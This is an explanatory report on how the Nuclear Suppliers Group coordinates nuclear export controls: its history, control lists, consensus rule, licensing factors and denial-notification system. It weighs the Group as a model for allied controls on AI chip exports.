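# How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works, and what it offers as a model for allied AI chip controls

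## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group is and how it grew to 48 governments

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary association of 48 governments that agree common conditions for nuclear exports and apply them through their own laws. It aims to keep civil nuclear trade from helping more countries build nuclear weapons, while letting that trade continue. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, publishes the Group's official description of itself. The current version, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), records that the Group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the Group's papers and keeps its records. Because no treaty created the Group, it uses the term "participating governments" rather than "members".

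The Group is also a possible model for how allied governments could jointly control exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. AI chips are the advanced processors that data centres use to train and run AI models.

### Why suppliers coordinate

An export control is a law that forbids companies to send certain goods abroad without their government's permission, called an export licence. Officials review the goods, the buyer and the stated use, and they can refuse the licence. A refusal keeps the goods from the buyer if only one country makes them, but if several do, the buyer can get them from another supplier, and the country that refused loses the sale without preventing the purchase.

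Britain faced this problem in the late 1970s. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs the case from British government archives. As early as 1976, officials in London knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices used in lifts and other ordinary machinery. Inverters that run at especially high frequencies can also drive gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A trade official doubted that export controls would stop Pakistan and worried about the effect on other business, but accepted them in October 1978 and urged Britain to persuade other possible suppliers to follow. British diplomats then approached eleven governments separately, five in countries they believed made such inverters and six in countries that might. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Some of the governments agreed to controls over the following years,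 but coverage stayed uneven.

A group of nuclear suppliers already existed at the time, but it had stopped meeting.

### From India's test to the first Guidelines

The first common rule for nuclear exports came from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply countries without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless safeguards apply. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty did not define the equipment, so fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to do so, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). France, a major supplier, had not joined the treaty and so took no part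 in what became the Zangger Committee.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026). No safeguards applied to the reactor, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed, Stewart notes. That July the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, and his staff discussed bringing the main suppliers together. Seven governments met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. American officials had decided against building on the Zangger Committee because its link to the NPT made it unacceptable to France.

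Eight more governments joined the talks in 1976 and 1977: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The fifteen governments agreed on their Guidelines in September 1977, and the IAEA published them in February 1978. The Guidelines required the buyer's government to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, to accept safeguards on them, to protect them physically and to control their resale. They also called for restraint in selling plants for enrichment and for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel.

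Canada, Britain and the United States wanted buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection and accounting for all the nuclear material in the country, but France refused to require this. Under the narrower rule that the fifteen governments adopted, a country could import a reactor, open it to inspectors, and run a second one without inspection.

### Thirteen years without a meeting

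The full Group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak 1993) attributes the gap to commercial interest, which made some suppliers unwilling to go beyond the conditions of 1977. Strulak, a Polish ambassador who took part in the 1970s meetings and chaired the one in 1992, gives the example of full-scope safeguards, which some governments tried and failed to bring back into discussion in the mid-1980s. Strulak argues that the Cold War was not the cause, since both Western and Eastern governments tried to revive the Group and failed.

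The archives Stewart read point to a more political cause. France regarded export rules tied to the NPT as discriminatory, and it expected another meeting to anger developing countries, which suspected the suppliers of acting as a cartel. The Carter administration concentrated on stopping reprocessing and moved that subject into a separate international study. Joseph Nye, the American official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had in effect put off full-scope safeguards indefinitely. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted the meetings to continue.

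Stewart has better evidence for why the meetings stopped, because the documents record what officials told one another at the time. But the American study was over by the early 1980s, so it can't explain why the meetings didn't resume later in the decade. Strulak's explanation covers those years, but Strulak gives it only as an opinion and names no government. In both explanations, a dispute over one condition halted work on everything else, including the uncontrolled goods that Pakistan was buying.

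The Guidelines stayed in force during the gap, and twelve more governments adopted them. Eight suppliers independently decided to require full-scope safeguards, from Canada in 1976 to Germany in 1990.

### Iraq and the revival of 1991–92

Iraq had joined the NPT and promised not to build nuclear weapons. The extent of its secret weapons programme became known after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had bought industrial goods that the Guidelines did not cover and used them to build nuclear equipment that they did. Many of the sellers were companies in the Group's own countries. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on the problem, later said that suppliers had already known of the gap, and that the war provided the political support for early agreement.

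Twenty-six governments met in The Hague in March 1991, and 27 met in Warsaw a year later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) closed the Warsaw meeting on 3 April by announcing controls on about 65 industrial items and making full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Participants also agreed to consult one another before approving the export of an industrial item that one of them had refused to export.

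By then France had changed its mind. It told other governments in March 1991 that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. Stewart points out that the condition had become popular, and that it no longer threatened trade among participants once all of them belonged to the NPT. The condition had two exceptions, for items essential to the safety of existing plants and for contracts already signed.

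### The two lists

Since 1992 the Guidelines have had two parts, each with its own list. Part 1 covers goods made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors. Its list is called the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. Only Part 1 makes full-scope safeguards a condition of export.

Part 2 covers goods that have industrial uses but could also contribute significantly to a nuclear weapons programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of machine tools, since a tool precise enough to make centrifuge parts also has legitimate uses in other factories. Inspectors could not track every such machine, so governments assess sales of items on the Dual-Use List before they happen. A government should refuse to export a listed item if the buyer means to use it in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear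 work outside safeguards, or if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to either.

When participants consider adding an item to the Dual-Use List, they ask whether countries seeking weapons have tried to buy it and whether controlling it is feasible and useful. They consider how many suppliers there are and how much of the item ordinary industry uses. The entries are narrow and technical. In 2025, for example, participants changed the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand. They lowered the outlet temperatures at which the controls apply and added helium to the entry (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

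### What a non-binding commitment is

Under Article III.2 of the NPT, each party "undertakes not to provide" the goods in question without safeguards. This is a duty in international law, so a party that ships a reactor without safeguards breaks the treaty, and other parties can treat the shipment as a legal wrong. The Guidelines are worded more softly, with principles that "should apply" to nuclear transfers, as quoted on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *updates and explanations* page. A government that accepts them makes a political commitment to the others. If it breaks that commitment, it can expect protests and a loss of trust, but it has not broken international law by that alone.

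The treaty duty is firmer than the Guidelines but narrower. Speaking for the Group's chair, Tropepi (2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*) told the NPT's review conference that Article III.2 does not cover technology (such as reactor designs) or dual-use goods. In 1974 the Zangger Committee also read the article as requiring safeguards only on the exported items and the material made with them. A government that sells an inspected reactor to a country with other, uninspected plants could therefore satisfy that reading and still depart from the Guidelines.

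National law makes the commitment binding on companies. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that in the United States, the Commission regulates exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy regulates nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items. The government's own compliance remains voluntary, because it writes the rules, grants the licences and can change its policy.

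Governments have tested that freedom. In 1994 Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India raised concern that Russia was not keeping to the condition of full-scope safeguards. In 2011 the United States led the Group in tightening its conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology. But in July 2026 it signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium and does not require it to accept the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's agreement for more intrusive inspection. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for stricter limits on weapons, argues that the United States risks weakening the credibility of guidelines it championed. Other participants can object and ask for consultations, but they have no court to go to and no agreed penalty to impose.

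The Group's informality had advantages. France said at the outset that it would not agree to institutions that formalised the suppliers' arrangements, so it would probably have stayed out if the others had demanded a treaty. Because the Group was independent of the NPT, it could also set stricter conditions than the treaty did, for a longer list of goods.

### From 27 governments to 48

The early figures below come from Strulak, and the later ones from the joining dates the IAEA published. East Germany dropped out of the count when Germany reunified in 1990, and Czechoslovakia became two participants in 1993.

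| Year | Participating governments | Who had come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 7 | The London seven |
| 1977 | 15 | Eight more European governments, from both sides of the Cold War |
| 1991 (March) | 26 | Twelve governments, among them Australia and Spain |
| 1992 | 27 | Austria |
| 1993 | 28 | The Czech Republic and Slovakia, in place of Czechoslovakia |
| 2002 | 40 | Argentina, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea, Brazil, Ukraine, Latvia, Belarus, Cyprus, Slovenia, Türkiye, Kazakhstan |
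| 2004 | 44 | China, Estonia, Lithuania, Malta |
| 2005 | 45 | Croatia |
| 2013 | 48 | Iceland (2009), Mexico (2012), Serbia (2013) |

Participation has not changed since. The official description of May 2026 gives 48 governments, and the Arms Control Association gave the same number on 9 November 2026.

Some new members were especially important. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea were new suppliers from outside the two Cold War blocs, and when they joined between 1994 and 1996, they weakened the old complaint that the Group was a northern cartel. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had emerged from the Soviet Union with no obligation to follow the Guidelines, and Ukraine also had the means to export.

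China's entry in May 2004 changed the Group most. Strulak had expected in 1993 that China would take longer to join than the others. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the country's regulations on nuclear and dual-use exports date from the 1990s, so it joined with national controls in place. All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT now took part. The Group gained a major supplier and, because it decides by consensus, another government that could block decisions. It has never been an alliance, since the United States and the Soviet Union both took part from the first meeting. A group of allies controlling AI chips would start without China and with governments that already agree on much more.

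Joining used to be simple. Until 1993 a government only had to write to the head of the IAEA to say that it would follow the Guidelines. Participants then grew worried that some governments would accept one part and not the other, and that the Group might split. At Lucerne that year they decided that a newcomer must accept both parts and that existing participants must agree by consensus to invite it. They now consider five factors, "among others". An applicant should:

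- be able to supply goods on the two lists, which includes goods in transit through its territory
- adhere to the Guidelines and act in accordance with them
- have a domestic export control system, based in law, that puts the commitment into effect
- belong to the NPT, a regional treaty such as the one that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, or an equivalent agreement, comply with it fully and, as appropriate, have full-scope safeguards in force
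- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them.

A government that meets all five still has no right to membership. India, which has not joined the NPT, has sought it for years without success.

A government outside the Group can still send the IAEA a letter declaring that it will act in accordance with the Guidelines, and the agency publishes the declaration. Israel did this in 2004, India, Pakistan and Namibia in 2016, Jordan in 2017 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. The Group lists these governments on its website and its chair keeps them informed of changes to the rules, but nobody in the Group verifies that they comply. Adherence brings no rights or privileges, though it counts as one factor if the government later applies to join. It also extends the reach of the Guidelines without giving another government the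 power to block the Group's decisions.

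## How the Group decides by consensus

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopts a proposal without a vote if no participating government objects, so any one of the 48 can block a common decision. The rule covers changes to the Guidelines and the lists, the choice of chair and the admission of new governments. Even inviting an observer requires consensus, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation. The rule does not cover individual exports, because each government decides on its own licences.

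### The meetings and who runs them

The Group works through five kinds of meeting, all of them confidential.

| Meeting | When | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Once a year | Decides on changes to the Guidelines and lists, reviews the past year and can set up working groups |
| Consultative Group | At least twice a year, in April and November | Leads the work between plenaries and discusses how to interpret or amend the Guidelines |
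| Technical Experts Group | As needed, alongside the Consultative Group | Advises on technical questions and drafts list entries |
| Information Exchange Meeting | Just before the plenary | Shares information on attempts to evade controls and on new technology |
| Licensing and Enforcement Experts Meeting | Around the plenary | Compares how national officials license exports and catch violations |

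Any member government may offer to chair the Group, and the others choose the chair by consensus, usually for a one-year term. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa chaired it in turn after 2022, and Argentina took over again for 2025–26. The chair coordinates the Group's work and meets with outside governments and companies, with help from the previous and next chairs.

Participants created the Technical Experts Group to keep both lists current. It grew out of a review between 2010 and 2013 that produced 54 amendments. Its members are nuclear scientists and other specialists, but Reitmann (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that some governments send their Vienna diplomats instead and others do not attend regularly. Reitmann works at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation.

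Participants share the work that a secretariat would do. Japan's mission in Vienna announces the meetings and supports the chairs. The United States runs the internal system for sharing information, and Germany's export control office hosts the public website. None of them has authority over the others. If a list entry is out of date, a government has to notice and propose a change.

### How a list change becomes a rule

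The 2025 amendment on turboexpanders followed the usual process. These gas-cooling machines are on the Dual-Use List because they can help produce heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium.

A change to a control list begins with a proposal, which the Consultative Group can refer to the technical experts. They consider whether an item is missing from the list, and whether an existing entry has obsolete figures or has been overtaken by new technology. For the Trigger List, they apply the NPT's test of whether an item is especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. An item on the Dual-Use List must be "significant" and "controllable", in the words of the description the IAEA publishes. The experts can also propose deleting an item that has become too widely available to control.

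The temperatures in the old turboexpander entry did not match those at which the machines run. The plenary in Cape Town agreed on new temperatures in July 2025, and the Group announced the updated list on its website that month. The chair sends such changes to the IAEA, which publishes a consolidated text every three years. The latest text, published on 21 April 2026, also includes the changes from 2023 and 2024.

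The Group also publishes the old wording, the new wording and the reason for each change, but not the name of the government that proposed it. One entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) covers tubes that can serve as the spinning rotors of gas centrifuges. The review that ended in 2013 had raised the maximum centrifuge diameter on the Trigger List from 400 to 650 millimetres. The same governments maintain the Dual-Use List, but they took ten years to raise its 400-millimetre limit on tube diameter to match. In 2023 they also restricted the entry to tubes with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres.

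Agreement at the plenary does not change national law. According to the Group's slides for the 2026 NPT review conference, each government chooses whether to act on the annual notice or wait for the IAEA's text. The European Union did not wait for the IAEA. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives the Group's July 2024 text, which predates the turboexpander change, as the source for the EU's new dual-use controls. A government that waited for the IAEA would have adopted the 2023 limit on tubes almost three years after the plenary agreed to it. The rules allow both choices, so companies in two participating countries can face different lists.

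### Seven years to tighten the rules on enrichment

The original Guidelines asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In February 2004, shortly after a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan came to light, US President George W. Bush asked the Group to refuse such sales to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Most participants rejected the ban, but the United States held out for it until 2008, when it accepted a list of criteria for buyers instead (Pretorius, *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, 2013).

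The most disputed criterion was the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access to undeclared sites. Brazil and Argentina had not accepted the Protocol and did not want the Group to force it on them. South Africa objected too, although its own Protocol dated from 2002.

Most of the other participants then made a deal with Brazil and Argentina. A November 2008 draft allowed a buyer to substitute a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA. In practice this helped only those two countries, which inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency. This left South Africa as the only objector. John Carlson, a former Australian safeguards official, wrote publicly that South Africa now seemed to be the chief obstacle.

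South Africa changed its argument, and its representative, Abdul Minty, told Pretorius in May 2011 that the country objected to the exemption, not to the Protocol itself. South African officials thought it hypocritical to demand the Protocol from everyone else while excusing two of the Group's own participants. Pretorius also points to South Africa's membership in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that regards extra conditions on nuclear trade as unfair. Egypt, another member, had no Protocol and would have lost access to the technology.

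Some richer countries had commercial objections to other parts of the draft. One proposal would have required suppliers to sell enrichment plants as "black boxes", which the buyer could operate but not copy. Canada, Spain and Switzerland worried that this would prevent their industries from importing and improving centrifuge technology.

Participants agreed on a final text on 24 June 2011 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. It moved the Protocol from the list of criteria to a separate paragraph. Under the new text, suppliers should approve a sale only if the buyer has full-scope safeguards and the Protocol in force or, "pending this", applies other appropriate safeguards with the IAEA, which can include a regional arrangement. Brazil does not read the "pending this" clause as requiring it to accept the Protocol eventually, while American officials said it meant the Group would keep the matter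 under review.

The new rule was stricter than a call for restraint, and even South Africa had accepted it. But agreement depended on a phrase that participants understood differently, and they need to settle its meaning only if someone proposes a sale to which it applies.

### The exception for India

India could not buy reactors or fuel under the 1992 rule because it had nuclear weapons and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. In July 2005, India and the United States announced plans for civil nuclear trade, which required an exception from the Group.

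In August 2008, participants failed to agree on a waiver allowing nuclear trade with India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that wanted firmer conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon. The Bush administration lobbied the reluctant governments at a senior level. On 5 September, India's foreign minister publicly repeated the country's commitment to its moratorium on testing, and the next day the remaining objectors dropped their objections.

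The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) permits exports to Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to separate those facilities from its military ones, accept an Additional Protocol, strengthen its export controls and help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. Governments reluctant to grant the exemption secured a requirement that suppliers report any Trigger List exports they approve for India, and a right to call for consultations, but not an automatic end to trade if India conducted a nuclear test. Each supplier could then stop its own exports, but a joint decision to stop would again need consensus.

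Any one of the 45 governments then in the Group could have kept the 1992 rule intact, but none was willing to be alone in a quarrel with the United States over one of its main foreign policy projects.

### India's application to join

The exception let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no part in making the Group's rules. India and Pakistan both applied to join in May 2016. The plenary in Seoul that June ended without a decision on either application, and neither country has joined since.

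China said that applicants must belong to the NPT, and that this was an international standard China had not invented. It also wanted participants to agree on a common approach to all countries outside the treaty before considering any one of them. Such an approach would cover Pakistan, China's partner, as well as India.

India replied that NPT membership is a factor for participants to consider, not a fixed condition. France had taken part for years before it joined the treaty. India also argued that the 2008 exception had already addressed its position outside the NPT, and that its participation would strengthen nuclear export controls. After Seoul, India's foreign ministry blamed procedural hurdles raised by one country, which it did not name.

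The published text supports India on the narrow point, since it says only that participants "should" consider the factors. Reitmann reports other objections within the Group: India already follows the Guidelines without being a member, adding a participant would make consensus harder, and material still passes between India's civil and military facilities. Because the meetings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many governments would still object if China dropped its objection.

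Consensus raises the stakes of admission. If India joined first, it could block Pakistan indefinitely, and no later majority could remove that power.

### Decisions since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two of the Group's participants at war. Reitmann (2023) wrote that the rift between Russia and Western governments prevented the 2022 plenary from adopting a public statement, and that tensions had made the Guidelines and lists harder to amend. China, with Russian support, had also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that presented export controls as an obstacle to development.

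By 2025 information sharing had also suffered, because governments were reluctant to give sensitive intelligence to countries they regarded as rivals. Reitmann warned that buyers could exploit the resulting inconsistencies.

The technical work continued. Tropepi told the 2026 review conference that participants had adopted list changes after the plenaries of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they also finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice, which left the arrangements it examined unchanged. Agreeing on a new temperature for a turboexpander is politically much easier for Russia and the United States than agreeing on a joint statement about world events. The Group's accounts from May 2026 end with the Cape Town plenary because they came out before July, when the 2026 meeting would usually be held.

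### Is consensus worth the delay?

Critics of the consensus rule can cite other examples besides India's application. The IAEA has long wanted to see the information that participants share about refused exports, because it could reveal a secret weapons programme. The agency still does not get it because some governments worry about commercial secrets. A handful of participants have also resisted proposals to make the Group more open.

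The best argument for consensus is that the Group cannot enforce its rules. A government that lost a vote could decline to change its own law, and its companies would keep selling to buyers that other countries had refused. If every supplier has accepted a rule, they should all be willing to apply it, at least at first.

Consenting to a rule did not guarantee that a government would apply it as the others understood it. Russia accepted the 1992 condition of full-scope safeguards, but between the late 1990s and 2007 it supplied fuel and equipment to India under the exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. In 2004 China used the exception for existing contracts to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other participants objected that the agreements the two countries cited contained no commitment to supply, and that Russia had not shown a danger to safety. Consent may still have had some effect,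 since both governments tried to justify their sales under the rules instead of rejecting them.

Consensus also makes existing rules hard to weaken. A majority that wanted to sell more freely could not abolish the safeguards condition by outvoting the rest. The Indian exception shows the limit of that protection, because a powerful government can pressure objectors who do not want to stand alone into giving way. Every member has the same formal right to object, but a large power can use it much more easily. South Africa was isolated in 2011 and won a change of wording, while China has held its position on India for a decade.

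Governments that cannot get the Group to agree can still adopt stricter policies or take other steps on their own. Eight suppliers required full-scope safeguards before the Group did, and Reitmann argued in 2023 that coalitions could carry out several reforms without waiting for everyone. This works well for publishing national statements or training officials in other countries, but less well for refusing exports, because the buyer can still go to a supplier outside the coalition.

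## How governments license exports and avoid undercutting one another's refusals

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to its own government, and the Group never rules on the application. Governments normally approve these applications. According to the description of the Group that the IAEA published in May 2026, almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

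Two governments can therefore give opposite answers to the same buyer. Participants try to avoid this by weighing the same factors and by notifying one another when they refuse a dual-use export.

### What a licensing officer weighs

For an item on the Dual-Use List, an officer first applies the Part 2 test on nuclear explosives and nuclear work outside safeguards. The government should also refuse if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach nuclear terrorists. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) contains the full Part 2 text, which tells officers to consider whether:

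- the buyer's country belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty and has safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities
- a country outside those treaties has, or is building, nuclear plants without safeguards
- the item suits the stated use, and that use suits the buyer
- the item is for an enrichment or reprocessing plant
- the country's government supports non-proliferation and keeps its obligations
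- the buyer has made secret or illegal purchases
- a government has already refused to let this buyer have an item, or the buyer has diverted an earlier purchase
- terrorists might obtain the item
- weak export controls in the buyer's country might let the item, or a copy of it, go on to someone else.

Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. An officer can look up a country's treaties in minutes, but needs technical advice to judge whether a machine suits its stated use. In *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, a 2007 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko point out that an officer can learn of earlier refusals only if governments collect and share that information. The Guidelines also don't assign weights to the factors, so two careful officers can disagree.

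Before approving the export, the government should obtain a statement from the buyer saying what the item is for and where it will be used, and an explicit assurance that neither the item nor any copy will go into a nuclear explosive or nuclear work outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the Guidelines, the exporting government also needs an assurance that nobody will pass the item to a third country without the exporting government's consent. Part 2 does not ask anyone to inspect the item after delivery, so a government that relies only on the statement and assurances might never learn that the buyer had violated them.

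The controls still apply to a listed component built into an unlisted machine if the component is the machine's main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Officials judge whether it is the main element partly by its quantity and value. Once they approve an item, the same licence covers the minimum technology the buyer needs to install, run and repair it.

For items on the Trigger List, the buyer's government gives the assurances. Since 1994, suppliers have also been expected to withhold approval unless they are satisfied that the export would not contribute to nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the Group's work on dual-use goods, observed that this brought judgement into otherwise objective rules.

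Participants have not agreed on detailed standards for national licensing, and their systems differ. A study by the law firm Pillsbury found that American controls on nuclear exports were in many respects more complex, restrictive and time-consuming than those of Russia, Japan, South Korea and France.

### Catch-all control

A buyer can also look for equipment that falls just outside the lists. Catch-all controls address this by requiring a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive. Participants added this requirement to Part 2 in 2004, though many already had such laws. In a 1998 American survey of the 35 governments then in the Group, 21 of the 29 that replied had catch-all controls.

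Those figures come from *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study of four groups of supplier governments by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The study found that national catch-all laws set different standards of proof. Some governments had to show that the exporter knew for certain that the goods would support a weapons programme, while the US government only had to show that the exporter knew or suspected it. American officials still found such cases hard to detect and prosecute.

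The Guidelines encourage but do not require governments to share information about catch-all refusals, so one government may not know that another has refused to license the same unlisted item.

### The 1992 memorandum

The no-undercut rule comes from a separate memorandum of understanding that the Group adopted at Warsaw in April 1992. The published text of Part 2 does not contain the rule and says only that suppliers should exchange information and consult "as necessary and appropriate".

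British government files help explain why there are two documents. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 41-43 from FCO 177-101* (2023) summarises a paper on the limits of using an IAEA circular to create obligations. The paper called for additional arrangements on exchanging information, updating the list, consultation and licensing policy, and proposed a memorandum. The archive's *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023) summarises a later file on the draft that a working group completed at Interlaken, Switzerland. The draft provided for denial notifications and let the subscribing governments exclude any government they did not want.

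Governments accepted the memorandum by exchanging diplomatic notes, all dated 3 April 1992 except Russia's, which is dated 16 June. The American Society of International Law published the text that year, using a copy from the US State Department.

Anthony and colleagues quote its main terms. A government that refuses to license an item on the Dual-Use List should give the others "prompt notification". Another government should not then approve an "essentially identical" transfer without consulting the government that refused. If it approves the transfer after consulting, it should notify all the others, and the restriction then ends. The quoted passages give no expiry date for a notice if nobody approves the sale, and no test for whether two transfers are essentially identical.

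### An invented order for a machine tool

Suppose that a company abroad orders a precision grinding machine from a manufacturer in Country A, saying that it makes car parts.

1. **Refusal.** Officials in Country A find that the machine is far more precise than the stated work requires. They also learn that the buyer has supplied an enrichment plant outside safeguards, so they refuse the licence.
2. **Notification.** Country A posts a denial notification on the Group's secure information system, which the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States developed. In 2002 a notice took two days on average to reach the other governments.
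3. **A second approach.** The buyer orders an equivalent machine from a manufacturer in Country B, which applies for a licence. An official there searches the system and finds the notice.
4. **Consultation.** Country B asks Country A why it refused. Country A explains, though it may hold back intelligence that it does not want to share. Country B may have new information, such as a different location for the machine.
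5. **Decision.** Country B decides for itself. If it refuses, it sends out a notice of its own. If it approves, it informs every participant.

If Country B consults Country A, disagrees with its refusal and approves the sale of the machine, that approval ends the restriction that Country A's notice created. Country C, or any other participating government, could then approve an essentially identical sale without consulting anyone.

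The buyer might also avoid a match by ordering a slightly different model or using another company's name. Country B would then have to judge whether the two transfers were essentially identical. If officials in Country A had quietly advised the manufacturer not to apply, Country B would have no notice to find. GAO learned that Australia, France and Japan discouraged some applications this way, and governments did not report these informal refusals.

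### A duty to consult

Descriptions of the no-undercut rule differ on whether a second government must also refuse. BXA, then the US Commerce Department's export bureau, wrote in 1999 that other participants "should" honour a denial notification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the notices as a way for other governments to deny the same request. Readers could conclude from either description that one refusal binds all participants.

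The memorandum creates only a duty to consult, and the government that refused first has no veto. The memorandum sets out what a government should do if it approves the transfer after consultation, so it does not require refusal. According to BXA's account, governments can consult if they disagree with a denial, and the Group's current description refers to "first consulting" the government that issued the notice. The second government must still apply the ordinary Part 2 test, but it makes its own judgement of the risk.

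The rule can therefore prevent one government from accidentally undercutting another's refusal. It also gives the government that refused a chance to present its evidence before the other approves the sale. If the second government still wants the sale after hearing that evidence, the rule allows it to proceed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate group that covers conventional weapons and related dual-use goods, had weaker requirements when GAO studied it. Its participants did not have to consult before approving an export that another had refused, and were only expected to report the approval afterwards.

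### What GAO found in 2002

GAO examined how well governments shared this information within the NSG, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Between August 2001 and September 2002, its staff reviewed official documents and lists of denial notifications and interviewed officials from the United States and eight other countries.

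GAO counted 951 denial notifications across the four export control groups, over periods that differed by group. Three countries had sent 66 percent of them. The United States accounted for a large share, but GAO withheld the names of the other senders because they were classified. The share of participants that had never reported a denial ranged from 45 percent in one group to 65 percent in another, so at least 45 percent of the NSG's participants had never reported one. Officials suggested that some governments received few applications or had not denied any. GAO could not check this because it had no access to other countries' licensing records.

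Several of the study's best-known findings concern the other groups, as the table shows.

| Subject | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a refusal | None, and inconsistent dates prevented GAO from measuring delays | Wassenaar had deadlines, which participants met about 36 percent of the time; its secretariat said the data were incomplete |
| Distribution of notices | Electronic, in two days on average | On paper, weekly in the Australia Group and monthly in the missile group |
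| Known missing reports | GAO identified no specific case | The United States did not report 27 refusals to the Australia Group |
| Reports of approved exports | None | Wassenaar participants reported some approvals every six months |
| Time to put list changes into national law | Within a year in the European Union | Up to 15 months in the United States for one set of Wassenaar changes |

Because NSG participants did not report approvals, they could do little to check whether others followed the no-undercut rule. A State Department official told GAO that participants policed themselves and that the rule rested on trust. Members of the older Zangger Committee, by contrast, agreed in 1974 to exchange confidential annual returns on exports, or licences for exports, to countries outside the NPT that had no nuclear weapons, according to a history in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026).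 The United States proposed in May 2002 that the NSG share approvals too, but some participants worried about revealing commercial information.

The State Department replied that the study had found no shortcomings that mattered for non-proliferation. The department said it knew of no case where a delay in updating national law had let a weapons programme obtain controlled goods. GAO answered that nobody tracked the delays, so the department could not show that they were harmless. The study showed that the records had serious gaps, but not that any buyer had exploited them.

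Later evidence is mixed. Anthony and colleagues reported in 2007 that experience with the electronic system seemed to have settled early worries about its security, but warned that a larger membership might make some governments less willing to share. By 2025, as the previous section described, political rivalry had made governments reluctant to exchange sensitive intelligence. The IAEA document says that participants have reported approved Trigger List exports to India at every regular meeting since the 2008 exception, which gives them a record of approvals for one country.

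National law has continued to lag behind the Group's decisions. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly BXA) issued a rule implementing changes the Group had agreed to in 2005, 2009, 2012 and 2013. At least some of the 2005 changes therefore took nine years to reach American regulations.

### When a government breaks ranks

The memorandum's no-undercut rule covers only items on the Dual-Use List, and only after another government has refused an essentially identical export. It could not have applied to the best-known disputes over participants' exports, because those involve reactors, fuel and enrichment technology, which are on the Trigger List.

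Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in January 2001, although 32 of 34 participating governments had declared at a special meeting in December 2000 that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Tarapur was under safeguards, but India as a whole did not meet the 1992 condition, so Russia relied on the safety exception. Several governments and the European Union protested, and the State Department publicly condemned the shipment.

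The other governments had therefore consulted Russia before the export, and almost all had told it they disagreed. The no-undercut rule would have required little more than this consultation, even if it had covered nuclear fuel.

As the previous section described, China defended its supply of reactors to Pakistan by citing the exception for existing contracts. The exception protected contracts that companies had already signed, but a government could also use it to continue a trade that the new rule was supposed to end.

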